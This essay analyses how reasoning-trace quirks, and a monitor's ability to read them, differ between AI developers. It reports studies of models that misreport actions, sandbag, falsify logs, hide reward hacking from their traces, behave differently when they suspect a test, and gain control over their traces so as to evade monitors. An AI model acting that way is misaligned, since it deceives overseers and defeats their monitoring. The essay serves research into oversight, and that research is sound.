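Some of the difference between models may also come from the grader. Three of Novita's traces scored 5, the highest score in that test. GPT-4o's explanations for these scores mention complex chemical notation, convoluted naming and repetition, all of which a chemist might find readable. Jose has received similar feedback that the grader scored some legible traces as hard to follow, but considers this a smaller problem than the hosting. The researcher who had trouble reproducing the R1 result found that different AI graders gave inconsistent scores, and suspected that some penalized Chinese words even when the words made sense in context.

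*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) defines legibility as whether a person can follow the reasoning. It separately measures whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. By this definition, a clipped note or a word of Chinese can be legible to a reader who knows the subject and the language. A legible trace could still leave out a crucial step. Neither measure directly tests strangeness, since a reader who had learned what "watchers" meant could follow a trace that used the word often.

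#### Removing the illegible text

The 36% rise in wrong answers after Jose cut off illegible text came from QwQ, not R1. Jose made each cut at the first piece that scored 6 or higher and discarded everything after it. The rise suggests that QwQ benefited from the later text, but doesn't show that the garbled words themselves helped.

A critic illustrated the problem with a made-up trace in which a model adds 43, 29, 86 and 12. It correctly reaches 72, then 158, then 170, but writes "marinade" several times between the steps. If researchers cut the trace at the first "marinade", they lose the remaining sums as well as the nonsense, and the model will probably answer less accurately. They would need to delete only the nonsense to find out whether it affects accuracy.

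Jose still thinks this experiment is interesting, and suspects that the results for Alibaba's models depend less on the host than R1's did, but isn't confident. Until someone repeats the QwQ tests on a server known to work properly, QwQ's score of 3.78 is only tentative evidence that Alibaba's models share the habit.

### Do DeepSeek, Qwen and Grok share the habit?

In October 2025, Owain Evans asked under 1a3orn's essay whether only OpenAI's models had weird traces. Jose replied that R1 and Grok 4 had them too, and QwQ to a lesser extent. Jose was willing to bet that Gemini did as well, and knew of no exceptions besides Anthropic's models. On that view, reasoning models normally produce strange language, and Claude is the exception that needs explaining.

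nostalgebraist reads the evidence the other way. They regard o3, and to some extent OpenAI's models in general, as the exception. They say they have read traces from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and several other families, and that none are nearly as strange as o3's. On one chemistry question, for example, R1 puzzled over a compound's name and wrote "Perhaps I misread the name." On the same question, o3 wrote "But vantage illusions parted." nostalgebraist chose this example to make a point, but the comparison is useful because the task is the same and both texts appear to be raw.

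The strength of the evidence varies by developer. For DeepSeek, it now favors nostalgebraist's view, at least on R1. R1's traces are public, and most of the evidence that they were illegible came from the faulty server. Another commenter on 1a3orn's essay thought they had seen the original R1 become incoherent when it seemed upset, and said the May 2025 version was sometimes incomprehensible too. They didn't say which host they used, so these cases could have the same cause as Jose's.

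Neither side has much evidence about Grok 4. xAI's API did not return reasoning text for that model in 2025, so it is unclear what Jose had seen. nostalgebraist's list includes Grok without specifying a version, and an earlier model such as Grok 3 mini would provide little evidence about Grok 4. Jose's opinion about Gemini was a guess. Nathan Helm-Burger, who remembered Gemini's reasoning from before Google began summarizing it, described it as unusually normal and legible.

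Even so, OpenAI is not the only developer whose models have produced gibberish. According to a Meta technical report quoted by Schoen, gibberish usually becomes less common early in reinforcement learning because it leads to lower rewards, but it can increase later if some garbled attempts succeed. The effect was strongest when Meta trained its model on programming tasks. Because Meta was describing its own model's training, a summarizer or an outside host is unlikely to explain the gibberish.

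DeepSeek's own account of R1-Zero also shows that mixed languages occur outside OpenAI. The clipped style of DeepSeek's later V3.2 is milder. It reads like hurried notes, quite unlike "illusions parted marinade".

People who read DeepSeek's and Alibaba's raw traces generally report not seeing o3's vocabulary. Their reports are fairly good evidence that conspicuous words are absent, because someone reading about chemistry would notice a run of "marinades", but weaker evidence about words like "watchers", which fit naturally into a sentence. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had trouble finding such words in o3 even with every raw trace available. An open-weight model could have its own subtle jargon that nobody has looked for carefully enough.

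### How much raw Claude text have people read?

Claude's reasoning may seem clear because Claude naturally writes that way, because Anthropic trained it to, or because the summarizer tidied the text that people saw. Schoen suspects training pressure on the trace, while nostalgebraist thinks Claude may have begun reinforcement learning with a clear style and kept it. Both assume that the clarity is real, but Helm-Burger suggested that Anthropic might be showing edited traces.

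Helm-Burger's suspicion matches Anthropic's stated practice for its newest models, since the API returns only summaries of their reasoning. It is at most partly right for older models, because customers could read Claude 3.7 Sonnet's raw reasoning and, according to Anthropic in 2025, most of Claude 4's.

The Claude 4 traces that Anthropic showed in full were short, but they should still have revealed a habit like o3's. By nostalgebraist's account, o3's traces are odd from the start and get worse. If Claude 4 had the same habit, its short traces and the openings of its long ones would have contained some similar language. In the test where o3 used "Redwood" most, the word appeared about 0.35 times per 1,000 reasoning tokens. At that rate, a favorite word of Claude 4's would have appeared about ten times in 100 traces of 300 tokens each. A reader might have overlooked ten uses of a sensible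 word like "Redwood", but would have been unlikely to miss ten uses of an out-of-place word like "marinade".

This argument doesn't rule out a habit that appears only late in long traces. The best evidence on that comes from more recent raw traces. The Claude Opus 4.8 traces that Betley and colleagues examined are full of ordinary English phrases, but the tasks were mostly about estimates and choices, not long problems in science or programming. In August 2026, Panfilov and colleagues, who recovered hidden traces from all three developers' models, judged that garbled reasoning appears more common in GPT models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, than in Claude or Gemini. They gave only one example alongside this remark, and no rates.

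### What survives unequal access

The quirk is well established. Researchers counted o3's odd words in raw traces, found them on ordinary science questions as well as in tests of deception, and saw that they became more common during training. No summarizer or outside host could have produced that result. The evidence for GPT-5 is weaker because it consists mainly of excerpts, but these contain several of the same words. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the established quirk is the use of non-Latin script.

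The evidence that OpenAI's models reason in stranger language than DeepSeek's is stronger than unequal access might suggest. Anyone can read DeepSeek's raw traces, while OpenAI hides its own and releases excerpts through a few partners. If both developers' models used odd words equally often, people should have collected more examples from DeepSeek. Instead, they have far more striking ones from OpenAI. The evaluators' close attention to o3 could offset some of DeepSeek's advantage in access, but thousands of outside readers would probably have noticed if R1's vocabulary were as conspicuous as o3's.

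Unequal access is a more serious problem in the comparison with Anthropic. Specialists studied o3's raw traces in detail, while most people who judged Claude's reasoning saw summaries, or only the beginnings of long traces. That would make o3 look stranger even if the models were alike. The evidence for a real difference comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the short Claude 4 traces and the few raw traces from Claude Opus 4.8. All of it supports the same conclusion, that OpenAI's models very likely do use odder vocabulary than Anthropic's. But it doesn't support any particular ratio or extend to either company's newest models.

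Whether the strange language is specific to OpenAI depends on the habit. The "marinade" and "illusions" vocabulary has so far turned up only in OpenAI's models, and perhaps only in o3 and models that inherited it. Language mixing is clearly not specific to OpenAI, since DeepSeek found it in R1-Zero. Gibberish isn't either, if Meta's account is typical of what can happen late in reinforcement learning. For language mixing and gibberish, Claude's clean record is the least informative part of the comparison, because a summarizer that writes fluent English would produce a clean record whether or not the hidden reasoning contained them.

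## Does showing or hiding the reasoning change the reasoning?

Showing or hiding the reasoning can change it, though probably less simply than people assume. A developer that shows its model's traces has a reason to train the model to write readable ones, while a developer that hides them can leave the text alone. If developers act on these incentives, two models could have different quirks because of their developers' access policies, and even a perfect correction for what summaries leave out would not remove the difference. DeepSeek clearly polished traces that it meant to show. But in most other known cases where a training signal depended on what the trace said or how it read, customers couldn't read the trace.

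### Two paths from access to the catalogue

A developer's access policy affects what readers observe in two ways. The direct effect is that summaries leave out much of the raw trace. The policy also affects the training pressure on the trace, which changes the quirks themselves and therefore what readers observe. The way the developer scores answers and actions also affects the quirks. People who compare quirks across developers usually care most about this last effect. For example, they want to know whether one company's way of rewarding correct answers makes its models write gibberish.

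Correcting for sensitivity and specificity accounts only for the direct effect of hiding or summarizing reasoning on which quirks are detected. It recovers the true rate of a quirk in each developer's models, but that rate already includes any effect training pressure had on the reasoning trace.

Suppose developers A and B score answers the same way, and both models would mix languages in 20% of traces without intervention. A publishes raw traces, so it adds a reward for keeping to one language, which cuts the rate to 5%. B publishes summaries and adds no such reward, so its rate stays at 20%. The table uses the sensitivity and specificity assumed earlier for raw traces (0.95 and 0.98) and summaries (0.30 and 0.99).

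| | A (raw traces) | B (summaries) |
|---|---|---|
| Rate with no pressure on the trace | 20% | 20% |
| True rate in the finished model | 5% | 20% |
| Rate that readers observe | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| Rate after a perfect correction | 5% | 20% |

Before the correction, the two developers' models appear equally likely to mix languages, because A's training and B's summarizer remove about the same amount of mixing from view. After the correction, B's model correctly appears four times as likely as A's to mix languages. B's way of scoring answers can't explain this difference, since A scores answers identically. To isolate the effect of answer scoring, a reader would also need to know what pressure each developer put on its model's reasoning traces and how much that pressure changed them.

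### Do developers polish the traces they show?

DeepSeek is the clearest example. To stop R1 from mixing English and Chinese as R1-Zero had, DeepSeek added the share of words in the target language to each attempt's score. Its training method compares attempts at the same question with one another, which can magnify small differences in score. For example, if all 16 attempts at an easy English question are correct, but eight have 5% of their words in Chinese, the scores differ by only 0.05. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns that into an advantage of +1 for the all-English attempts and −1 for the others, so training makes the all-English attempts more likely solely because of their language.

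To measure how the reward affected performance, DeepSeek trained a small model based on Alibaba's Qwen with and without it. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the model increasingly mixed languages during training without the reward, but not with it. Mathematics scores were about the same either way, while coding scores were slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer readable text.

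Other models drift in a similar way. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) reports that, as reinforcement learning continues, traces revert to the language that dominated pretraining, and performance collapses in languages with little training text. If a model's traces stay in one language, its developer may therefore have intervened to prevent this drift.

R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns in its traces, but DeepSeek found that users preferred reasoning using "I", so it also trained R1 on example traces written that way. This is the best evidence that showing a trace leads developers to train it, because users have no preference about text they never see. To interfere less with the reasoning, DeepSeek based its helpfulness reward only on the final answer, but its safety reward also covered the trace.

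Anthropic's history doesn't fit the same pattern. When it showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's raw reasoning, it said it had not applied its usual character training to that reasoning. The documented cases of Anthropic's training affecting the reasoning text come from later models, after it began using summaries.

OpenAI took the opposite approach to DeepSeek's in 2024. It said it would leave o1's traces untrained so that it could monitor them, and would hide them from users. The value of monitoring might be the real reason for both decisions. OpenAI says in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) that monitoring a model's trace can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and answers. A developer that believes this has a reason to leave traces untrained whether or not customers can read them. If that is OpenAI's reason, making it publish its raw traces might not change how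 it trains them.

Causation could also run the other way, with strange reasoning text leading a developer to hide it. An OpenAI representative said that o3-mini's raw trace stayed hidden because it was hard to understand.

A developer that hides its model's reasoning traces may still train them. In a forum discussion of o3, Schoen said that OpenAI's safety training had directly trained the model's traces through supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate examples. The examples taught o3 to reason about safety rules before acting. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 2024 statement, unless OpenAI meant only that it would not score traces during reinforcement learning.

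Google's current policy is closer to OpenAI's original argument. It hides Gemini's raw traces and says, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, that it avoids training directly against the systems that monitor those traces. Google showed raw traces in AI Studio until May 2025, but there is no public comparison of how it trained them before and after it hid them.

In September 2026, TNW (2026) described a dispute over GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight. Reports suggested that OpenAI had deliberately accepted less visibility to make the model more capable. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, complained of "confused reporting". If the reports were right, the pursuit of capability would be another cause, unrelated to what customers see, of strange or uninformative traces.

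### Traces that developers graded by accident

OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that they sometimes exposed reasoning traces to the reward by mistake during training. This means that the grader, often another language model, could read the trace when it scored an attempt. The scores did not necessarily favor tidy reasoning or penalize bad thoughts, and some may not have depended on the trace at all.

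| Developer | Models | What happened | Share of training affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Graders could read the trace | 1.5% of attempts |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | Staff had unclear priorities about avoiding exposure | Not stated |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | A technical error, mostly near the end of training | Less than 0.01% |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | A separate technical error | About 8% of episodes |

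OpenAI found its cases by building a system to detect this kind of mistake and running it on past training. It then looked for damage in two ways, which Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses. First, it checked whether seeing the trace changed the graders' scores and found no easily measurable effect. Second, it tracked a monitorability score, roughly how well a reader of the trace can detect misbehavior, which stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. OpenAI also reran the training for another affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and its monitorability score did not change.

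Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI that the damage was probably small. Its main reservation is that training could have suppressed rare remarks. If GPT-5.4 Thinking had mentioned a hostile goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader had marked down only those, the penalty would have applied to about 15 attempts in every million. That is too few to move an average score, but the model might still have learned to stop mentioning the goal. The reviewer put the chance that training suppressed something of this kind at perhaps 3%. OpenAI staff thought the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons.

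A small share of training can also be a lot of text. The reviewer guessed that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens. OpenAI's checks could not rule out that the trace changed the grader's verdict 1% of the time, and 1% of 1.5% of ten trillion is 1.5 billion tokens. OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded traces, nearly all with more affected samples than any of the released models. This grading did not substantially change the properties OpenAI tested, but OpenAI did not test for rare admissions of misaligned goals.

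This matters for a catalogue of quirks because many interesting entries are rare remarks. Remarks about hidden graders, for instance, are very rare in ordinary ChatGPT traffic. A model could stop making such remarks while its traces otherwise looked the same.

There is less public evidence about the effect on Claude. In Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Claude's traces reveal much less of its reasoning than those of OpenAI's models. Greenblatt thinks training is largely responsible, but not mainly the accidental training against the chain of thought. Claude may not distinguish sharply between its trace and its answer, so rewards for polished answers could also produce polished traces. This effect, called spillover, can happen even if no grader reads the trace, and it could happen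 at any developer, whatever its access policy.

The article also praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its training signals away from reasoning traces, but OpenAI later disclosed accidents of its own. Companies that check for exposure and publish what they find will look worse than companies that do neither, so the lack of a similar disclosure from Alibaba or xAI is weak evidence of how they train their models.

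### Pressure does not always tidy a trace

The clearest measurement of how pressure can change a model's reasoning comes from a mistake at Google. In a small training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to what the model wrote in its reasoning trace as well. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the case as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

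During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the traces, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the trace, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that penalizing the trace led the model to mention hacking less. These figures come from a run that was not part of any production model, so they don't describe a Gemini that people use.

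If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, a model that took 100 at the start would take 126 at the end. It would admit about 89 of the first 100 but only 80 of the 126. Someone who counted admissions in the raw traces would report about a 10% improvement in a model that had become worse, because the traces' sensitivity to shortcuts would have fallen from 0.89 to 0.64. The assumption that raw traces have high sensitivity therefore holds better for odd words, which are either in the text or not, than for cheating, which a model may not mention in the text.

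Training can also make models more open about what influences their answers. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues first trained models to acknowledge when a cue in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors a certain answer, influenced them. They then used reinforcement learning in an environment that gave a high reward for following such cues to wrong answers. The initial training raised the rate at which models acknowledged a cue's influence from 8% to 42%, and reinforcement learning raised it further to 94%. After both stages, 6% of responses were undetected reward hacks, compared with 88% for models that skipped the initial training.

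Both groups of models went through the same kind of reinforcement learning, with the same incentive to cheat. The difference between them came from their earlier training on what to write about the cues, but a cataloguer comparing them would probably call one group honest about cheating and the other secretive.

If Schoen is right that safety training caused most of o3's long repeated strings of odd words, then training pressure on the reasoning trace made it harder to read, even though OpenAI was presumably trying to teach o3 to reason clearly about rules. Schoen has not established why. The effect might be peculiar to the examples OpenAI used, or to training a model to imitate text after reinforcement learning has already changed how it writes.

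Schoen and nostalgebraist interpret this differently. Schoen thinks reinforcement learning tends to make words drift from their ordinary meanings unless a developer intervenes, and that sudden polished English should make people suspect pressure to keep the reasoning legible. nostalgebraist objects that this view is hard to test if illegible traces count in its favor and its supporters can attribute any legible trace to undisclosed pressure. nostalgebraist also points out that the one intervention on o3 with a known effect made its traces less legible, so it is odd to assume that unknown interventions elsewhere made traces more legible.

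R1's language reward shows that at least some interventions do what the developer intends, though the objection is a good one. The effect seems to depend on what the signal rewards. Rewarding English words made the model use more of them. When a penalty for shortcuts took the trace into account, the model admitted to shortcuts less often. Training on examples about safety rules apparently had an unwanted side effect. The effect may also depend on how readily a model can adjust its trace. Cheng notes that Gemini models, even weaker ones, control their traces better than OpenAI's do, so the same pressure might change a Gemini trace more.

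A reader who knows only that a developer put pressure on its traces therefore cannot tell whether a quirk should be more or less common. In the invented example with A and B, the pressure reduced language mixing, so the direction of the error was predictable. With o3, pressure may instead have made the odd words more common.

### Quirks that spread through copied traces

A developer's choice to show or hide reasoning can also affect the quirks of other developers' models. Anyone can collect visible traces and train another model on them, and DeepSeek invited customers to do this in its 2025 documentation. If the traces contain a habit, the new model may learn it along with the reasoning.

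DeepSeek itself trained six smaller models, four based on Alibaba's Qwen and two on Meta's Llama, on about 800,000 examples from R1's development. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model later mixed languages during reinforcement learning, as R1-Zero had. It could have inherited the habit, but Alibaba also trains Qwen on a lot of Chinese and English text, so the model might have mixed languages even without training on DeepSeek's examples. A Llama model would be a better test because its pretraining text has much less Chinese.

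Copying can make a quirk look universal. Suppose one open developer's reward design gives its model a strange habit, and five other developers train on that model's traces. Someone who then finds the habit in all six developers' models might conclude that reinforcement learning in general produces it. But the habit arose only once, so the six models are not independent evidence.

Hiding traces has nearly the opposite effect. Willison suspected that OpenAI did so partly to prevent copying. If rivals cannot easily copy o3's traces, "marinade" and "illusions" will tend to stay within OpenAI's models, even if other companies' models would have learned them just as readily. An accidental habit can therefore look like a property of all reasoning models if it begins at DeepSeek, but like a distinctive trait of one company's models if it begins at OpenAI.

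Rival developers can still train models on summaries. A model trained this way might write headings and cheerful remarks in its own raw trace. The habit would come from a summarizer, but it would be a real quirk of the new model, and researchers could not tell where it came from by reading the raw trace.

Traces also pass from one model to the next within a company. Redwood Research says that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of earlier ones, which could carry forward the effects of an old mistake after OpenAI has fixed it. Redwood raises a similar concern about Claude. Schoen guesses that every Claude reasoning model has in effect had substantial training on its trace, through spillover or examples from its predecessors. If so, comparing an affected Claude model with a supposedly unaffected later one would underestimate the effect of that training, because both models would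 show it.

### When the model loses its own earlier reasoning

Some systems hide the reasoning trace from the model as well as from the user. The software deletes the trace after the model answers, so at the next turn the model's input includes the conversation but not the reasoning behind its earlier answer.

In 2025, the research lab Transluce proposed that losing access to earlier reasoning was a possible cause of o3 sometimes claiming to have taken actions it had not, such as running code. Suppose a user asks for a large prime number and then asks how the model found it. The model can no longer see its reasoning, so it has to reconstruct a plausible history from the answer. A model that learned from human text could easily write "I ran a short program", since a person might say that. Saying that the earlier reasoning is no longer available would be more accurate, but training may seldom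 have rewarded that reply.

Discarded reasoning can explain invented actions only when the model is describing an earlier turn. It can't explain a false claim in a first answer, because the model still has access to the reasoning behind that answer while writing it. If discarded reasoning is an important cause, false claims should be concentrated in answers to follow-up questions and become rarer when the software keeps the earlier reasoning. Rewards for convincing answers could also lead a model to invent actions, but without this pattern.

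Developers decide separately whether to hide a trace and whether to discard it. A developer can show users a trace but delete it before the next turn, or hide a trace but return it to the model in encrypted form. The customer's software has to send the encrypted text back, so whether the model keeps its earlier reasoning can depend on how the customer wrote that software. Two researchers could test the same model and find different rates of invented actions because only one of their programs returned the encrypted text. The difference would be visible in the answers, but neither the model's reward design nor the researchers' access to its trace would explain it.

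## Would raw traces from every developer make the comparison fair?

Raw traces from every developer would make comparisons of wording much fairer, because no summarizer would have added or deleted anything. But they would not settle comparisons of content, since models differ in how much of their reasoning they write down, and a raw trace omits any thought the model didn't write. For example, researchers have counted remarks about tests and graders in raw traces, and the counts are still hard to compare.

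### The case for yes

In the earlier example of two identical models, one seemed to show a quirk three times as often as the other because its developer published raw traces and the other's published summaries. If both published raw traces, a careful reader would make similar errors with each, and most of the false difference would disappear. Researchers would then also be able to compare o3's most overused words with Claude's and Gemini's.

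Raw traces are nearly all a reader needs to compare quirks of wording, because the reader can check the text directly for oddities such as a model writing "marinade" while solving a chemistry problem. Researchers would still have to match the tasks and use a properly configured host.

The argument is weaker for a habit such as thinking about graders. People mostly care about text about graders as evidence of whether the model takes oversight into account when it decides what to do, and a model could take it into account without writing about it.

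### How OpenAI measured metagaming

Schoen and Nitishinskaya define metagaming very broadly, as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario. The model doesn't have to be right about how it is being graded, or decide whether it is in training, a test or real use. It counts as metagaming if the model follows an instruction only because a monitor might catch it disobeying. Nearly every time o3 suspected an alignment test, it was also metagaming.

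An automated grader read o3's raw traces to measure metagaming, supplemented by separate measures suited to each test. Results were mostly reported as the share of samples with at least one instance. During one stretch of reinforcement learning, remarks that the task looked like an alignment test rose tenfold on alignment tests but stayed at zero on tests of ability. Metagaming in the broader sense increased on both. Over the same stretch, the model did not get significantly better at telling tests from real use when asked directly. It may therefore have become more inclined to raise the subject without becoming better at recognizing tests.

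How often a model shows signs of test awareness also depends partly on what it could gain or lose in the scenario. In one test, the researchers told the model that it was being evaluated and that a high score would stop OpenAI from deploying it. Signs of test awareness increased over training in this version, but not when a low score would stop deployment.

Longer traces do not explain the increase in metagaming. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while the number of reasoning tokens stayed about the same. The researchers could check this easily because they were comparing stages of one model, whereas models from different developers often write traces of very different lengths.

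The table compares o3 at the end of this stretch of training with the version that OpenAI released after safety training.

| Test | Samples with metagaming | Samples with misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible programming task | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not stated |
| Deliberately scoring badly | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

The last row matters most for comparing developers. The released model may have stopped thinking about oversight in this test, or it may have learned not to write about it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had every raw trace and could not yet tell which had happened. If the two figures had come from two developers' models, a cataloguer would have recorded a twentyfold difference in metagaming that might only be a difference in what the models wrote.

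### Test recognition in the developers' own reports

According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs of evaluation awareness in that model than in GPT-6 Astra. Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) compares six models' behavior in a test of whether AI agents respect warnings with their behavior in similar situations in real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that these models wrote that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases.

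All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their beliefs about the test's purpose seem to explain much of this gap. Runs in which the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. In a separate experiment, telling the agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it a right or wrong purpose changed the results substantially. A simple count of remarks about tests would combine runs with right and wrong guesses, even though the models behaved very differently in them.

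Even OpenAI's own figures are hard to compare. In March 2026, Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of internal Codex conversations. The lowest real-use rate in the November study is 460 times as high. The models were different, and the March figure included only cases a person had confirmed, but much of the gap probably comes from the choice of conversations. The March sample came from general traffic, while the November one came from moments when an agent encountered a warning or something similar. Comparing one company's rate from the first kind of study with another's from the second would show a large difference between developers even if none existed.

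In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, Anthropic tried a different kind of measure called steering, which means changing a model's internal activity in a direction derived from pairs of contrasting texts. One text in a pair might suggest a test and the other real use. Steering can reveal whether a sense of being tested affects what a model does, even if the model never mentions it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya tried similar pairs on o3 with mixed results. In some tests, steering the model toward either "test" or "real use" removed its misaligned actions.

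A result from steering can't be compared with a percentage of written remarks. Even two percentages would be comparable only if both companies had used the same scenarios, definition and grader. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes a more standard set of indicators, one for each of five conditions that must hold for monitoring to work. When several indicators show a problem, the earliest failed condition suggests where monitoring first went wrong. If every developer reported the same indicators, outsiders would at least know when two cards contained measurements of the same thing.

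### Remarks per task or per token

Suppose all of that has been standardized, and one reader has the raw traces from models A and B on the same task. A's trace is much longer than B's.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Remarks about tests | 5 | 2 |
| Remarks per task | 5 | 2 |
| Remarks per 1,000 tokens | 0.5 | 1.0 |

A makes two and a half times as many remarks as B per task, but B makes twice as many as A per 1,000 tokens. Both calculations are correct, so a catalogue of quirks could list either model as the one that makes more remarks.

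Which measure is more useful depends on how the habit arises. If a remark about tests could turn up in any sentence, the rate per token is the natural measure, and B would have made ten remarks in a trace as long as A's. But a model may consider the grader only when it has a decision to make, such as whether to hand in unfinished work. A's extra 8,000 tokens of calculation would then have given it no more occasions for a remark, and the rate per token would make A look less concerned with graders than it is.

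The share of traces with at least one remark, which OpenAI mostly uses, has its own bias toward long traces. Suppose two models both make one remark per 10,000 tokens on average, at random points, but one writes traces of 10,000 tokens and the other writes traces of 2,000. If λ is the expected number of remarks in a trace, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λ). That chance is 63% for the longer traces (λ = 1) and 18% for the shorter ones (λ = 0.2), so the model with longer traces would appear to have the quirk three and a half times as often.

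A researcher can report all three measures so that readers can see where their results differ, but none of the measures captures reasoning that a model doesn't write down. If B took the grader into account three more times without writing it down, the two models would be equally preoccupied with tests, but B's trace would not show it.

### An experiment with two readable models

For a few months in early 2025, anyone could get raw traces from both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. That April, Anthropic researchers published an experiment in which they gave both models test questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude's trace mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1's did 39% of the time, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for following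 hints to wrong answers, and the models often made up justifications for those answers without mentioning the hint.

The choice of models fits what outsiders could read at the time. Anthropic could read its own models' traces whatever its public policy, so access limited only the choice of rival. OpenAI was hiding its raw traces and Google's API returned no reasoning text, which ruled out the best-known alternatives. Alibaba's QwQ was also readable, though, so access doesn't fully explain the choice. The comparison included nothing about OpenAI's or Google's models, and people who later cited it as evidence about "reasoning models" were generalizing from two models whose traces were readable.

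Both models are now old, and the rates are mainly of historical interest. The rates also depend heavily on the test. *Lie to Me* (2026) ran a similar experiment and found that R1 acknowledged hints 66.6% of the time, averaged over five types of hint, with rates for individual types ranging from 31.0% to 87.8%. That average is almost 28 percentage points higher than R1's average in the original experiment, a difference twice as large as the original 14-point gap between Claude and R1. Someone who compared Claude's 25% from the original experiment with R1's 66.6% from *Lie to Me* would mistakenly conclude that R1 was far more candid, even if they had raw traces from both models.

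The ranking of models can also depend on the type of hint. In the same study, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 96.4% of hints about the grader but only 24.2% of those that appealed to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. It would appear to be among the models that acknowledge hints most often or least often, depending on which type a researcher chose.

A low rate should also be compared with a baseline. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned such cues significantly more often than models without reasoning training. A trace that doesn't mention a hint may also still represent the reasoning accurately. Exame describes work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showing that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the mention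 test counted as faithful under other measures.

### Can models control what they write?

A clean trace is better evidence if the model could not have cleaned it up. In March 2026, researchers from OpenAI and several universities published a study of how well models can control their traces. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks paired a problem with an instruction about the trace, such as to write only in lowercase or to avoid a certain word. A model's score was the share of its traces that followed the instruction.

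OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* gives scores from 0.1% to no more than 15.4% for "any current frontier model". Models often noticed that they were failing and carried on. In one case, GPT-5.2 was supposed to avoid the logic term "XOR" but used it several times, noted the mistake, and then used it four more times.

Business Standard lists the 13 models. I have grouped them here by developer, with the text an ordinary customer could get.

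| Developer | Models | Text available to customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3, o4-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | Summaries |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss 20B and 120B | Raw traces |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Raw traces |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | Raw openings, then summaries |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 14B and 32B | Raw traces |
| DeepSeek | R1 | Raw traces |

The study included no Google models, perhaps because outsiders could not get Gemini's raw traces. OpenAI could read its own models' traces in full, but did not specify in its account which text it scored for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. If any of that text came from a summarizer, the scores could be wrong in either direction. A model that reasoned in lowercase as instructed would fail if the summary used normal capitalization, and a model that used a forbidden word would pass if the summary left it out.

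Reports also differ on the highest score. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, well above the 15.4% at the top of the range in most reports. Most likely, OpenAI no longer counted that model as "current". If so, the usual range leaves out the highest score, which belongs to the only Claude model in the study whose raw traces were fully public.

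The reassuring result did not last long. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that on traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. That is a very large increase within one developer's models, though the figures aren't directly comparable with the March range, because models control short traces better than long ones. *Astra is hard to monitor* adds that Claude models used to have much more control over their traces than OpenAI's, and that Astra has now caught up.

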